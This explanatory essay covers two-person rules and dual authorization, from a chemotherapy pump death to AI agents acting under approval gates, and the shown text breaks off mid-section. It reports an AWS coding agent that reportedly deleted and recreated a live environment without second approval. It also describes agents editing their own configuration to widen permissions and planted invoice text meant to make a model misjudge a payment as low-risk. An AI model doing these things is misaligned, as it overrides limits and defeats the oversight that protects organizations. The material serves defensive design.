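# Two-person rules and dual authorization when AI advises or acts

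## What a two-person rule does and where AI enters it

A two-person rule allows an action only if two qualified people take part and either can stop it. Banks apply it to large payments, hospitals to high-risk drugs, armed forces to nuclear weapons, and IT departments to commands that could damage a whole system. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history for Sandia National Laboratories, describes the rule in use by the 1850s, when an English railway company carried gold in safes with two locks and kept the keys in different towns. AI systems can now read the same order as the two people, work out the same dose and, with access to the right software, release the payment or run the command themselves. Organizations that use two-person rules must decide what part, if any, these systems should play.

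A death at a Canadian cancer center in 2006 shows what the second person is for. On July 31 a nurse was preparing an infusion of fluorouracil, a chemotherapy drug, for a 43-year-old woman who was to receive 5,250 mg over four days through a portable pump. The pump had to be set in milliliters per hour, but the doctor's order gave only the total dose, so the nurse had to divide it by four days, by 24 hours per day and by the concentration of the solution. The nurse did not divide by 24 and got 28.8 mL per hour instead of 1.2.

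The unit required a second nurse to check the pump setting. The nurse who came was on the way to another task and could not find a calculator, so she or he did the sum mentally and on a scrap of paper, confirmed the setting and locked the pump. Both nurses signed. The bag ran empty that evening, and the patient died on August 22. This account comes from the *Fluorouracil Incident Root Cause Analysis Report* by ISMP Canada, a medication-safety institute that the hospital's governing board called in. According to *Important Findings from an In-depth Analysis of a Medication Incident*, by Dobish, Greenall and Hyland, the Alberta Cancer Board released the report in May 2007 so that others could learn from it.

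The second nurse was there to recalculate the rate from the order, because a colleague who starts again will seldom omit the same division. Even a rough estimate would have exposed the error, since a bag of about 130 mL running at nearly 30 mL per hour lasts a little over four hours. But the pharmacy label prominently displayed 28.8, the volume in mL per 24 hours, with the correct hourly rate in parentheses after it, so the label seemed to confirm the wrong rate. ISMP Canada listed 16 causes, including the lack of any process to make the two checks independent.

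### Forms of the rule

Dual authorization is the form of two-person rule in which a system carries out an action only after two separate approvals. NIST's *dual authorization*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, also requires that each approver be able to detect incorrect or unauthorized security procedures in the task, a condition people often forget. Two-person control is the usual name when two people must watch over material continuously instead of approving a single step, and NIST's *two-person control* has much the same condition.

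Banks use maker-checker, in which one person enters a transaction and another releases it. The maker starts from an invoice or a customer's request, while the checker may start from a form the maker has already filled in.

In an independent double-check, the second person works from the source records without knowing the first person's answer. Shared Health's *Performing an Independent Double-Check by Visual Verification*, a poster for health workers in Manitoba, tells the second practitioner to do every calculation without looking at the colleague's figures before comparing results. In a primed check, the second person already knows what to expect. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the US Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), gives the example of someone who holds up a syringe and a vial and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?", so the colleague looks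 for five units.

Both kinds of check leave the same two signatures on the chart. A hospital can therefore have dual authorization, with two approvals before every action, without any independent checking.

### Honest mistakes and lone insiders

The rule is meant to catch honest mistakes and to stop a lone insider from deliberately misusing legitimate access. Official definitions tend to combine these aims. For instance, the two-person concept in the US Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) is meant to limit and detect chances for a lone individual to perform "an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure".

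Catching mistakes and stopping insiders call for different checks. A nurse who has left a 24 out of a calculation would be glad to have a colleague find the error, and will cooperate with the check. An embezzler picks the moment, prepares the paperwork and chooses the colleague least likely to look. A check against mistakes can therefore still help if people sometimes skip it, but one meant to stop insiders is worth little if the insider can skip it.

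In the railway gold theft of 1855, one key to the safes was kept in London and the other in the port of Folkestone, so that nobody on the train could open the safes. The thief later confessed to getting a wax impression of the London key from a contact inside the company and taking an impression of the Folkestone key, which an employee kept in an unlocked cupboard. Skill at spotting errors would not have prevented the theft, because one person with copies of both keys could open the safes.

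The rule also offers little protection against two people who act together, willingly or not. Pedersen also describes the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Belfast, in which criminals took relatives of two bank officials hostage. The officials, who both had vault keys, let the robbers in after closing time, and the robbers took £26.5 million. The usual remedy for willing collusion is to rotate the duty, as NIST suggests in its security control for privileged computer commands, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*.

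### What makes a second checker worth having

The second checker is whoever must agree to an action besides the one who proposes it. Five conditions determine whether this second approval is a useful check.

The checker has to know the task. For a drug, ISMP wants both practitioners not only to match the syringe to the order but also to ask whether the dose suits the patient's weight, age and laboratory results and whether the drug fits the diagnosis, because the syringe can match an order that is wrong.

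The checker also needs to be able to see the error. A pharmacist can find a wrong dose in an order, but cannot see what a nurse later types into a pump at the bedside. At the Canadian center, the pharmacy staff who produced the label did not know how the pump worked.

Independence is harder to arrange, because keeping the two people apart does not guarantee it. ISMP distinguishes errors that arise within one person, such as a miscalculation, from errors that arise from the surroundings, such as a badly designed label. A colleague working alone will usually catch a miscalculation but can misread the same label in the same way. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats both checks.

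The checker also needs the authority to refuse. Junior staff may hesitate to question a senior colleague, or may let the colleague talk them out of a doubt that was correct. One way to deal with this is to make stepping in a duty, as the Air Force does for its two-person teams. Finally, the checker needs a separate identity, with a key or password that the first person cannot use. This hardly matters for catching mistakes, but it is the most important requirement on the list for protecting against an insider.

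### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose two people check an order, and they miss wrong orders at rates m1 and m2. If their misses are independent, both miss a wrong order with probability m1 × m2. Two people who each miss 10% of wrong orders would then together let through 1%, which is why two-person rules are attractive.

Real misses tend to fall on the same orders. Let r be the correlation between them, with zero meaning that they are unrelated. The joint miss rate becomes:

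m1·m2 + r·√(m1(1−m1)·m2(1−m2))

The square root is the product of the two standard deviations, and multiplying it by r shows how much more often both checkers miss the same error than they would by chance. If each misses 10% of errors, the square root is 0.09, so a correlation of 0.3 adds 2.7 percentage points to the 1% that both would miss by chance. The pair then misses 3.7% of errors, nearly four times as many, although neither checker has become worse. When the first misses an error, the second misses it 37% of the time instead of 10%. An independent second checker who missed 37% of all errors would be just as useful.

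A few shared errors are enough to produce a correlation of that size. If three of 100 wrong orders rest on a false entry in a record that both checkers trust, both will miss those three. If each checker also independently misses seven of the other 97, each has a miss rate of 10%, and the pair lets through about 3.5 orders on average, three of them because of the false entry.

Correlated errors can also remove most of the benefit of adding a weaker checker. If a person misses 10% of errors and a machine misses 1%, together they miss 0.1% when their misses are independent, a tenfold improvement over the machine alone. At a correlation of 0.3, they miss 1.0%, to the nearest tenth of a percent. The person adds almost nothing in that case, because the person also misses almost every error that the machine misses.

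The points above concern mistakes. An insider who wants a bad order approved will look for the kind that the second checker nearly always misses, so the checker's average miss rate is a poor guide to the risk from insiders.

### What a second approval costs

Every approver adds delay. If approvers act in turn, their waiting times add up, and if they act at the same time, the delay is as long as the slowest one takes. NIST tells organizations to weigh the risk of delay where public safety or the environment depends on an immediate response.

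Approvers also refuse good orders. If each wrongly refuses 2% of them, independently of the others, two approvers block about 4% and three nearly 6%. If ten of 10,000 orders are wrong, a single approver who misses 10% of errors catches nine on average. A second, independent approver with the same error rates catches another 0.9 of an error on average and blocks about 196 more good orders. If the two approvers' misses have a correlation of 0.3, the second catches only 0.63 of an error more, and still blocks about the same number of good orders if wrong refusals remain independent.

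That may be worthwhile for a chemotherapy pump and absurd for a routine painkiller. ISMP advises against double-checking all drugs even within the high-alert group, which are those most likely to do serious harm when someone gets them wrong. Part of the reason is that too many checks can cause staff to miss more errors, because they run short of time for each check and sign without checking properly.

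### Four roles for an AI

Take the infusion pump again and put an AI system in the room. There are four things it could do about the two-person rule.

An AI system could enforce the rule. The software would keep the pump locked until two nurses had each entered a rate without seeing the other's, and would block the infusion if the rates differed. It would not need to assess the dose itself. Missile silos have long used hardware in a similar way, with launch keys placed too far apart for one person to turn both (Wellerstein, 2018, *Two-man rule*). Ordinary software can handle most of this. AI becomes useful where applying the rule takes judgment, such as deciding which of a thousand different computer commands are dangerous enough to need a second person.

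An AI could act as an adviser, giving information or a recommendation without being able to carry out the action. Here it would read the order, calculate 1.2 mL per hour and report that the pump setting is 24 times too high, and the two nurses would still decide. If the recommendation appears before the second nurse has done the calculation, that nurse's check is primed, but if it appears afterward, it is closer to a third check.

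The hospital could keep AI out of the check, so that both nurses work from the order and the label without seeing any AI output about this infusion. It could still use AI for other things, such as redesigning the label or reviewing the records the next day.

The AI could instead count as one of the two required parties. One nurse would program the pump and the AI would approve the setting, so no colleague would be called away from another task. The roles can also be reversed. An AI agent, a system that can carry out actions itself through software tools, proposes the action and must wait at an approval gate until a person approves it. Some existing rules leave a little room for counting an AI as one of the two. In the payment-card industry, the PCI Security Standards Council's *dual control* requires two or more separate "entities (usually persons)".

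The roles can overlap, but some combinations are unwise. If a system both gives one of the two approvals and controls the lock that counts them, an attacker needs to compromise only that system.

### Where the disagreement lies

People who favor different roles mostly agree on what a good second check would look like. They part on questions of fact.

One question is how much a second check catches in ordinary use, when the people checking are tired and have other work waiting. If it catches a lot, replacing the second person with an AI is risky, and making sure the check happens is clearly worthwhile. If it catches very little, enforcing the rule strictly will mostly produce signatures without much checking, and an AI approver would not have to catch much to do as well as a person.

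Another question is whether AI makes the two checks less independent. When both people see the same recommendation, both can repeat its errors. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice or to miss what it fails to flag, would raise r even while the advice lowered m1 and m2. Whether the advice helps the pair therefore depends on how independent their checks were without it. As an invented example, suppose advice halves each person's miss rate from 10% to 5% and leaves their misses correlated at 0.3, so the pair now misses about 1.7%. If their misses were fully independent before, the pair missed 1%, and the advice has made it worse. If their misses were already correlated at 0.3, the pair missed 3.7%, and the advice has cut that by more than half.

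The remaining dispute is whether an AI can fill a person's place. Testing can establish whether it knows the task and sees the relevant records, and an organization can give it the power to refuse. Ensuring that it is distinct from the other approver is harder. A person who proposes a payment may control both approvals if they can also edit the AI's instructions, choose the documents it reads or log in as its administrator. An AI under separate control does have the advantage that robbers cannot force its approval by taking its family hostage. The card industry's definition also makes both entities "equally responsible" for protecting the materials involved. Testing cannot settle who answers for the AI's share of that responsibility, so somebody has to decide.

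## The case for having software enforce the rule

A written two-person rule depends on busy people following it. At the Canadian cancer center, the second nurse at least came and signed. If people skip the second check entirely, the organization may not find out until something goes wrong. Software can block an action until two different people have approved it.

People skip checks even when they believe in them. SonarSource surveyed 1,100 developers and found that 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it to a project. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* cites these figures along with an analyst's remark that developers under pressure to deliver faster give the AI too much latitude. SonarSource has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells a code-checking tool, and its survey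 asked about checking in general, not about review by a second person. Still, a two-person rule that relies on goodwill is unlikely to be followed much more reliably under pressure.

With AI agents, one person can also complete both steps of a two-person rule. An agent often works with the permissions of whoever started it. If the software counts the agent's proposal as one step and that person's click to approve it as the second, the record shows two steps although only one person decided anything.

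### The Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, let the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper explained that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions, and that the engineers did not need the second person's approval that such a change would normally require. The newspaper also reported a second outage involving another coding tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use for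 Kiro, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

Amazon rejected this account in February 2026. It blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a user takes on), and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. Amazon said the event affected one service in one of 39 regions, and that no customers asked about it. The service was AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but it had earlier told the Financial Times only that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon neither confirmed nor denied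 that the agent had deleted the environment.

The case for enforcement is the same whether the AI or the engineer was at fault. Both accounts describe access that was too broad, and Amazon afterward made peer review mandatory for access to production (live) systems. Kiro's default prompt goes to the user running the agent, so it would not have brought in a second person. Software that required a colleague's approval would have given someone else the chance to stop the change before it ran, though nobody can say whether that colleague would have done so. The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the new rule covers access by an agent.

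Amazon tightened its rules again in March 2026, after outages on its retail site. Junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes a temporary program of "controlled friction" for about 335 critical retail systems. Amazon again played down AI's role. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the company said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the real problem was that its systems had let a user error have a wider impact than it should have. An enforced second approval is supposed to prevent that kind of failure.

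### How enforcement works

The standard text is control AC-3(2) in SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security controls. It calls for organizations to enforce dual authorization for privileged commands or other actions that they specify, and the stated reason is insider threats. The catalog has separate entries on dual authorization for deleting backups and wiping storage media, which an insider might well want to do alone to cover their tracks.

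AC-3(2) requires approval from two authorized "individuals". The broader control it belongs to covers both users and processes acting on their behalf, and an AI agent is such a process. An engineer and the engineer's agent may therefore have two accounts, but they are still one individual and cannot satisfy AC-3(2) by themselves.

NIST lets each organization choose how to enforce the rule. If an engineer asked an agent to delete an old customer database, the software would have to do six things.

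The software first classifies the action. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide for companies that build agents, lets read-only operations run without review, requires one reviewer for low-risk changes and calls for stricter approval of financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders. The classification combines fixed facts, such as the command and its target, with signals such as the time of day or a sudden burst of requests. Deleting a customer database belongs in the strictest class, where an organization with a two-person rule would require a second person.

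Next the software identifies the requester, which is hard if the agent is using the engineer's password, because everything the agent does will be logged as the engineer's work. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends that each agent have its own identity and cryptographic keys. It also recommends keeping a registry of known agents and denying access to any others. It illustrates the risk with a scenario that security engineers call a "confused deputy". An attacker compromises a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, inherits the agent's excessive privileges and approves payments, while the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every step.

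The software then excludes the requester, and any agent acting for the requester, from giving the other approval. The engineer's request can count as the first approval, but nothing more from the engineer's side counts. In symbols, let A be the set of approvals for an action and p(a) the person responsible for the account that gave approval a. The action may proceed only if

|{p(a) : a ∈ A}| ≥ 2

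so the software counts people, not accounts. An engineer who approves once directly, once through an agent and once from a test account still counts as one.

GitHub, the platform on which many programmers store and review code, applies this exclusion to its own agent, Copilot. When a programmer asks Copilot for a change, Copilot can open a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to the project. Copilot is listed as the author, so the programmer who asked for the change could otherwise pass as an independent reviewer. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that this programmer's approval does not count toward the number a project requires, and that another reviewer must approve before anyone can merge the change. The rule has no effect in projects that don't require approvals, and it does not address whether an AI reviewer's approval should count.

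The fourth step is to get the second approval through a channel the agent cannot write to. If the engineer's colleague approves by typing "yes" in a chat that the agent controls, a compromised agent can type "yes" too. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) propose a two-part test. A compromised agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that runs. AWS describes an arrangement that can meet the first part. The workflow pauses and sends a token to a separate approval application, the reviewer decides there, and the application uses its own credentials to return the answer.

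The agent must also be unable to change the rules it works under. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing on which agents can edit files in a user's project folders freely but, in the normal approval mode, must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory. Its designers had noticed that an agent could otherwise edit its own configuration and so change its permissions. The cyber agencies also say organizations should prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges.

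Fifth, the software binds the approval to the final action. Kodathala and colleagues describe a version of this in European payment rules, where the code a payer enters becomes invalid if the amount or payee changes. For the database, the software can compute a short fingerprint from the full command, including the database name, and compare it with the approved command's fingerprint just before running the command. If the agent has switched to another database after the approval, the fingerprints differ and the software blocks the deletion.

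A command can become wrong after it is approved, even if the command itself doesn't change. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested a bank transfer that a user had approved only if a certain reserve stayed in the account. Another authorized payment then lowered the balance so much that the transfer would break this condition. With Agno, a software framework for running agents, the transfer still went through in all four runs with each of three language models. Checking a fingerprint of the amount and payee would not have caught the problem, because neither had changed. The software has to check the conditions again when it executes the command, or ask for a new approval.

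The same experiments also tested whether pressing "Reject" stopped the action. Deng and colleagues replayed 59 publicly shared workflows for the automation tool n8n, and in four of them the action went ahead after a rejection. Three did not check the answer before they sent a customer reply, queued a video or published a social media post. The fourth correctly followed its rejection path but then wrote "Approved" in the status field. An inspector reading any of the four workflows would have found an approval step, so an organization has to test a rejection and check what happens.

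Last, the software logs the decision. AWS says the log should record the reviewer's identity, the times of the request and the answer, the operation, the decision and any escalation. The agent should have no write access to this log. In another of the cyber agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider tells a software-update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. TechInformed reports that the agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a human reviewer has approved it.

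### Why advocates prefer fixed code

Either fixed code or a language model could enforce the two-person rule. Fixed code compares identities, counts approvals and matches fingerprints. A language model could read each request and judge whether the rule applies to it. Most of the guidance on enforcement gives fixed code the final decision.

*Before the Tool Call* (2026) writes the requirement as a function:

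authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

T is the action the agent wants to take, P is the agent's identity with its permissions and limits, and Π is the set of written rules. D is the decision, which is to allow, deny or escalate, and L is a signed log entry. The same inputs must always give the same decision, with no language model involved in reaching it. If the agent's identity has expired or the rules are unavailable, the decision is to deny. No route may let the action run unless the decision is to allow it.

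One reason to have software enforce the rule is predictability. An organization can test a short program that checks for two approvals far more thoroughly than a model that may respond differently to two wordings of the same request. The AWS security blog describes a product that blocks every action by default and allows only those that a written policy permits, and argues that reasoning about policies has to be easier than reasoning about an agent's behavior. AWS has since gone further with Greenlight, a service released in preview in December 2026. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that Greenlight uses mathematical proof to establish that an agent will stay within its rules, whereas ordinary testing covers only the cases someone thought to try. The proof applies only to the rules as written, so if nobody listed a dangerous command, the agent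 can run it without breaking any of them.

The other reason is that a language model can be manipulated. AWS warns against having a model classify a request's risk if it also reads the untrusted material that comes with the request, because an attacker can plant text there that makes the request look low-risk. For example, an invoice might contain a hidden line stating that the finance department has already cleared the supplier. Code that checks only the amount and account number ignores the line, but a model might classify the payment as low-risk because of it. An insider has an even better opportunity because they have time to try different wordings until one works.

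An insider can also get around fixed rules by learning where they stop. If payments above $10,000 need a second person, an embezzler can send two of $6,000. Another fixed rule that adds up payments to the same account would prevent this, but someone has to think of it first. A language model may detect an odd pattern that no rule describes. AWS allows a model's assessment as an extra input that fixed code then rechecks. A cautious design lets the model add a requirement for a second approval but never remove one, so an attacker who fools the model still faces the fixed rules.

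Kiro now combines fixed rules with review by a language model. *Introducing "Approve for me" in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) describes an optional feature that applies the user's rules first and sends any action they do not cover to the model, which approves it, blocks it or asks the user. In a week of internal use, the rules settled about 70% of actions and the model reviewed the rest. This is not a two-person rule, since the only person involved is the user. Many users had grown so tired of prompts that they switched on "trust-all-tools", a setting that turns approvals off and is still available. Under a two-person rule, someone other than the user would have to control that setting.

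### Urgent work and emergency overrides

Software that correctly enforces a two-person rule can still block an action that is needed. If the only other authorized engineer is asleep when an attacker gets into the network, the engineer on duty cannot shut down the affected servers. Faulty software can also fail to carry out actions that have been approved. In a test of the agent framework CrewAI, Deng and colleagues found that it recorded approvals but, after certain kinds of pause, never returned to the approved step. It left 336 of 672 approved actions undone. After a repair to the code, it completed all of them.

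An earlier wording of NIST's AC-3(2), reproduced in Tenable's *AC 3(2)*, said that organizations do not require dual authorization when public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response. The current text only tells organizations to consider the risk of requiring it in those cases. Emergency shutdowns are therefore no longer exempt by default, and each organization has to decide whether they need dual authorization.

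Having more reviewers available is part of the answer. AWS recommends a time limit on every request, after which the software notifies other reviewers or escalates to management, and usually blocks the action if nobody responds. Blocking suits a payment, which can wait until morning. Where waiting could kill someone, the usual solution is an emergency override. NIST's control AC-3(10) allows named roles to use an audited override under conditions the organization defines in advance, such as a threat to human life.

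Hospitals call emergency access to a restricted record "breaking the glass", after the fire alarm. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* lists the usual safeguards: the clinician must give a reason, the system logs the access automatically and someone reviews it afterward. A doctor can open an unconscious patient's record within seconds, but a doctor who looks up a neighbor out of curiosity will have to explain it later.

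When staff can authorize themselves in exceptional cases, doing so can become routine. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorizing themselves. The 12,298 people who did so made up about 45% of users. Many of them may have had good reasons, but nobody could have checked every case. At five minutes each, reviewing one access for each of those 50,000 records would take more than 4,000 hours, so an insider's improper access could easily go unnoticed.

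Medication cabinets on hospital wards have the same problem. Nurses can override the cabinet to take out a drug before a pharmacist has verified the order. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, found many studies of unnecessary overrides. The studies attributed these to queues at the cabinet, poor training and confusion about when an override was permissible. Some of the remedies had little to do with the cabinet itself, such as getting doctors to write prescriptions on time. Another was requiring a specific medical reason for each override, which would also show administrators why nurses were bypassing the check.

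Reviewing an override later helps a lot with honest mistakes, because it shows the organization where its normal process is too slow. It does less for the rule's other aim, stopping insiders, because it can only deter them, and the deterrent is weak if the money is already abroad or the insider has resigned. An organization could reasonably allow overrides for opening a patient's record or shutting down a server, but not for sending a large payment or deleting the backups.

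### Two approvals without two judgments

The other main objection is that the software can ensure that two people approve an action, but not that either of them thinks about it. A software lock that only counted signatures would have let the two nurses at the Canadian center proceed.

This objection is largely right for honest mistakes. As an invented example, suppose a second checker catches 90% of errors but staff skip one check in five, so the rule catches 72% of errors overall. If enforcement restores the missing checks and staff do them as carefully as the rest, the figure rises to 90%. If the people who used to skip the check now click "approve" without reading, and catch only 10% of errors that way, enforcement takes up everyone's time and raises the figure by only two percentage points, to 74%.

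The case for enforcement is stronger against insiders than against mistakes, which fits the reason NIST gives for AC-3(2). An embezzler will make sure that the fraudulent payment is among the one in five that nobody checks. When software enforces the rule, the embezzler has to deceive a colleague, recruit one or steal a colleague's credentials, and each of these can fail. Even if a colleague approves the payment without reading it, the log records their name and the time.

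Software can also do a little to improve reviewers' judgment. AWS warns that reviewers who must approve everything will start to rubber-stamp, and it recommends reserving human review for risky actions and giving reviewers the full context, including the agent's reasoning. But a reviewer who reads that reasoning before forming a view is primed by it, and a persuasive explanation of a wrong action may be worse than no explanation.

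When the answer is a number, the software can avoid this by requiring two separate entries that match, as the locked infusion pump does. A misleading label could still lead both nurses to the same wrong rate. Most of what AI agents propose, such as changing a program or deleting a database, has no single number that a second person could work out and type in.

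## The case for having AI recommend and people decide

When checking a single number can't reveal that an action is wrong, the second person has to use judgment, which takes time. People who favor an advisory role for AI would use it to direct that time. The AI points out where a second look is likely to find a problem and supplies what the checker needs. The two people still decide whether to call a colleague, how closely to look and whether to go ahead, and they can overrule the AI whether it advises more caution or less.

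The case depends on two claims. One is that second checks take so much attention that organizations should put them where they catch the most problems. The other is that people who understand a situation sometimes have good reason to depart from a rule.

### Fewer checks, better placed

ISMP advises against double-checking every high-alert drug, so hospitals have to choose the ones that most need it, such as intravenous opioids, insulin, heparin and chemotherapy. Before requiring a check, a hospital should ask which errors the check is meant to catch and whether something else would catch them better. A bedside barcode scanner is more reliable than a colleague at confirming the patient, drug and dose, but a colleague may be better at catching a wrongly programmed pump.

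ISMP's example of misplaced effort is the repeated checking of a chemotherapy patient's body surface area, which staff use to work out the dose. The prescriber calculates it, the electronic record recalculates it, a nurse practitioner confirms it and several pharmacists check it again, yet nobody may be verifying that the order is for the right cycle and day of treatment. Having another nurse recalculate the surface area would add almost nothing, but an AI adviser that could see the records of all these checks might notice that nobody had verified the cycle and day.

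There is little direct evidence that selective checking works better. Only two of the 13 studies in a skeptical review by Koyama and colleagues (2019) tested checks limited to the most dangerous drugs, according to ISMP's reply, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*.

An AI can help a second checker catch more errors by choosing which payments to check, but only if its choices include enough of the errors. In an invented example, ten of 1,000 payments are wrong and the checker has 500 minutes. Spending half a minute on each payment catches 40% of the errors, or four. The checker could instead spend two and a half minutes on each of the 200 payments that the AI scores as riskiest, and catch 80% of the errors among those. This catches more errors overall only if more than half of all the errors are in the 200, because 80% of half is 40%. If seven of the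 ten are there, the checker catches 5.6 on average, but if only four are, the average falls to 3.2, which is fewer than the four caught by checking every payment.

Breast screening provides the best evidence that an AI score can be good enough to decide whether one or two people review a case. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, software scored each mammogram's risk and sent it to one radiologist or two accordingly. AI-supported screening found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for standard screening, with the same rate of false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were no more common (1.55 per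 1,000 women with AI support, against 1.76 without). *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the research, puts the reduction in reading work at 44.2%.

The software also helped the radiologists detect cancers, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from moving second readings to riskier cases. Unlike tumors, embezzlers can adapt to a risk score.

Companies that build AI agents can sort actions in a similar way. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* describes three tiers. The agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions on its own, takes medium-risk actions with an operator's knowledge, and waits for a person's approval before taking high-risk or irreversible ones. An automated filter removes actions that break company policy before reviewers see them, so reviewers can spend their time on ambiguous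 cases. AWS tells companies to write the tiers into fixed policies, so the approach mixes advice and enforcement.

Regulators also favor matching scrutiny to risk. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and communications regulator, IMDA, accepts that people can't practically monitor everything agents do at scale. It recommends human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that several agents agree on moderate-stakes actions and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. This gives AI more than an advisory role, because agents can approve moderate-stakes actions without a person.

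In guidelines issued in October 2026, Singapore's central bank told financial institutions to manage AI risks in proportion to their size. The guidelines take effect a year later, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that the bank plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents.

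### Room to depart from the rule

A nurse working alone at night has no colleague to double-check a drug. A rigid two-person rule would leave the patient untreated or push the nurse to get a signature later from someone who never saw the drug. For such cases, ISMP Canada suggests other safeguards, including prefilled syringes, single-dose packages and barcode scanning. An AI adviser could recommend a check by a second nurse by default, but the nurse could explain why that is impossible and use one of these safeguards instead.

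Discretion also lets staff add checks. A nurse who finds an order odd can call a colleague even if the AI has raised no concern. But experienced staff can misjudge where checks belong. ISMP warns that they often regard the amount of double-checking on their unit as exactly right, and resist both dropping checks and adding them.

### One payment, four forms of advice

Suppose a clerk enters a payment of $48,000 to a regular supplier. The company requires two people only above $50,000, so the clerk could send it alone. Two days earlier, someone emailed new bank details for the supplier from an address that differs from the real one by a single letter. The clerk has not noticed. An AI adviser could help the clerk and the finance manager in four ways:

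| Form of advice | When it appears | What the clerk sees | What the manager sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for a second person | As soon as the clerk enters the payment | A notice that the bank account is new and a colleague should check | The payment and its documents, if the clerk asks for a check |
| Risk score | Before the manager chooses what to check | Nothing | The payment near the top of a ranked list, with a score of 82 out of 100 |
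| Brief for the second checker | When the manager opens the payment | Nothing | The old and new account numbers, the email, and the phone number in the original contract |
| Comment after both judgments | After each has separately recorded "pay" or "hold" | A comment that the sender's address is wrong by one letter | The same comment at the same time |

In the simplest form, the AI recommends bringing in a second person and the clerk decides whether to do so. This lets the clerk use what they already know. A clerk who has already phoned the supplier on a known number can record that and go ahead. The arrangement relies entirely on the clerk being honest and paying attention.

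A risk score leaves the decision to the manager, who can spend more time on the riskier payments. The clerk who enters a payment should not see its score, because a dishonest clerk could keep changing the details until the score fell.

A brief can save the manager a search through several systems, but its contents matter a great deal. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to judge whether AI-written sentences were accurate, and showed different groups different parts of an AI assistant's output. They focused on sentences the assistant was unsure about. In an earlier round, unaided people had judged these more accurately than the AI (71.3% to 60.5%), so they were a good use of human effort.

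Showing workers search results and quoted evidence worked best. When the assistant's verdict was right, workers who saw only this evidence were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for those without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did not do measurably worse than unaided workers. Workers who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict were correct up to 86% of the time when it was right, but did worse than unaided workers when it was wrong. The manager's brief should therefore show the email and the account numbers without adding "probably genuine".

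This result counts against AWS's advice to show reviewers the agent's reasoning, and against the confidence score that IMDA suggests. IMDA warns that a model's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. The evidence also stopped helping once the workers had more practice, and a version with verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate. An experienced finance manager may need a different brief from a new manager, or no brief.

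Sometimes a brief has to explain the action itself. IMDA describes a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent that translates complicated commands into plain language, for example by explaining that a command will back up a database without changing it. A manager who cannot read the command can then understand the request, but has to trust the translation.

If the AI comments only after both people have judged a payment, it can't influence their first answers. The system holds the payment while they read the comment, and they can change their minds or release the payment with a reason. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a similar arrangement on 15,356 women in Germany. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and any case with the AI's highest score then went to a joint meeting.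 Double reading found 105 cancers, and adding the AI found ten more. Cases for the meeting rose from 1,403 to 2,264, and the number of women called back rose from 689 to 838. This kind of advice saves no human work, so a company would probably use it only for its riskiest payments.

### The actions nobody flags

Whoever sets the cut-off for a risk score decides which actions escape scrutiny, and may set it to suit the budget. U.S. Bank did this with software that flagged possible money laundering. That software did not control whether transactions were released, but a score that assigns second checkers would have the same problem.

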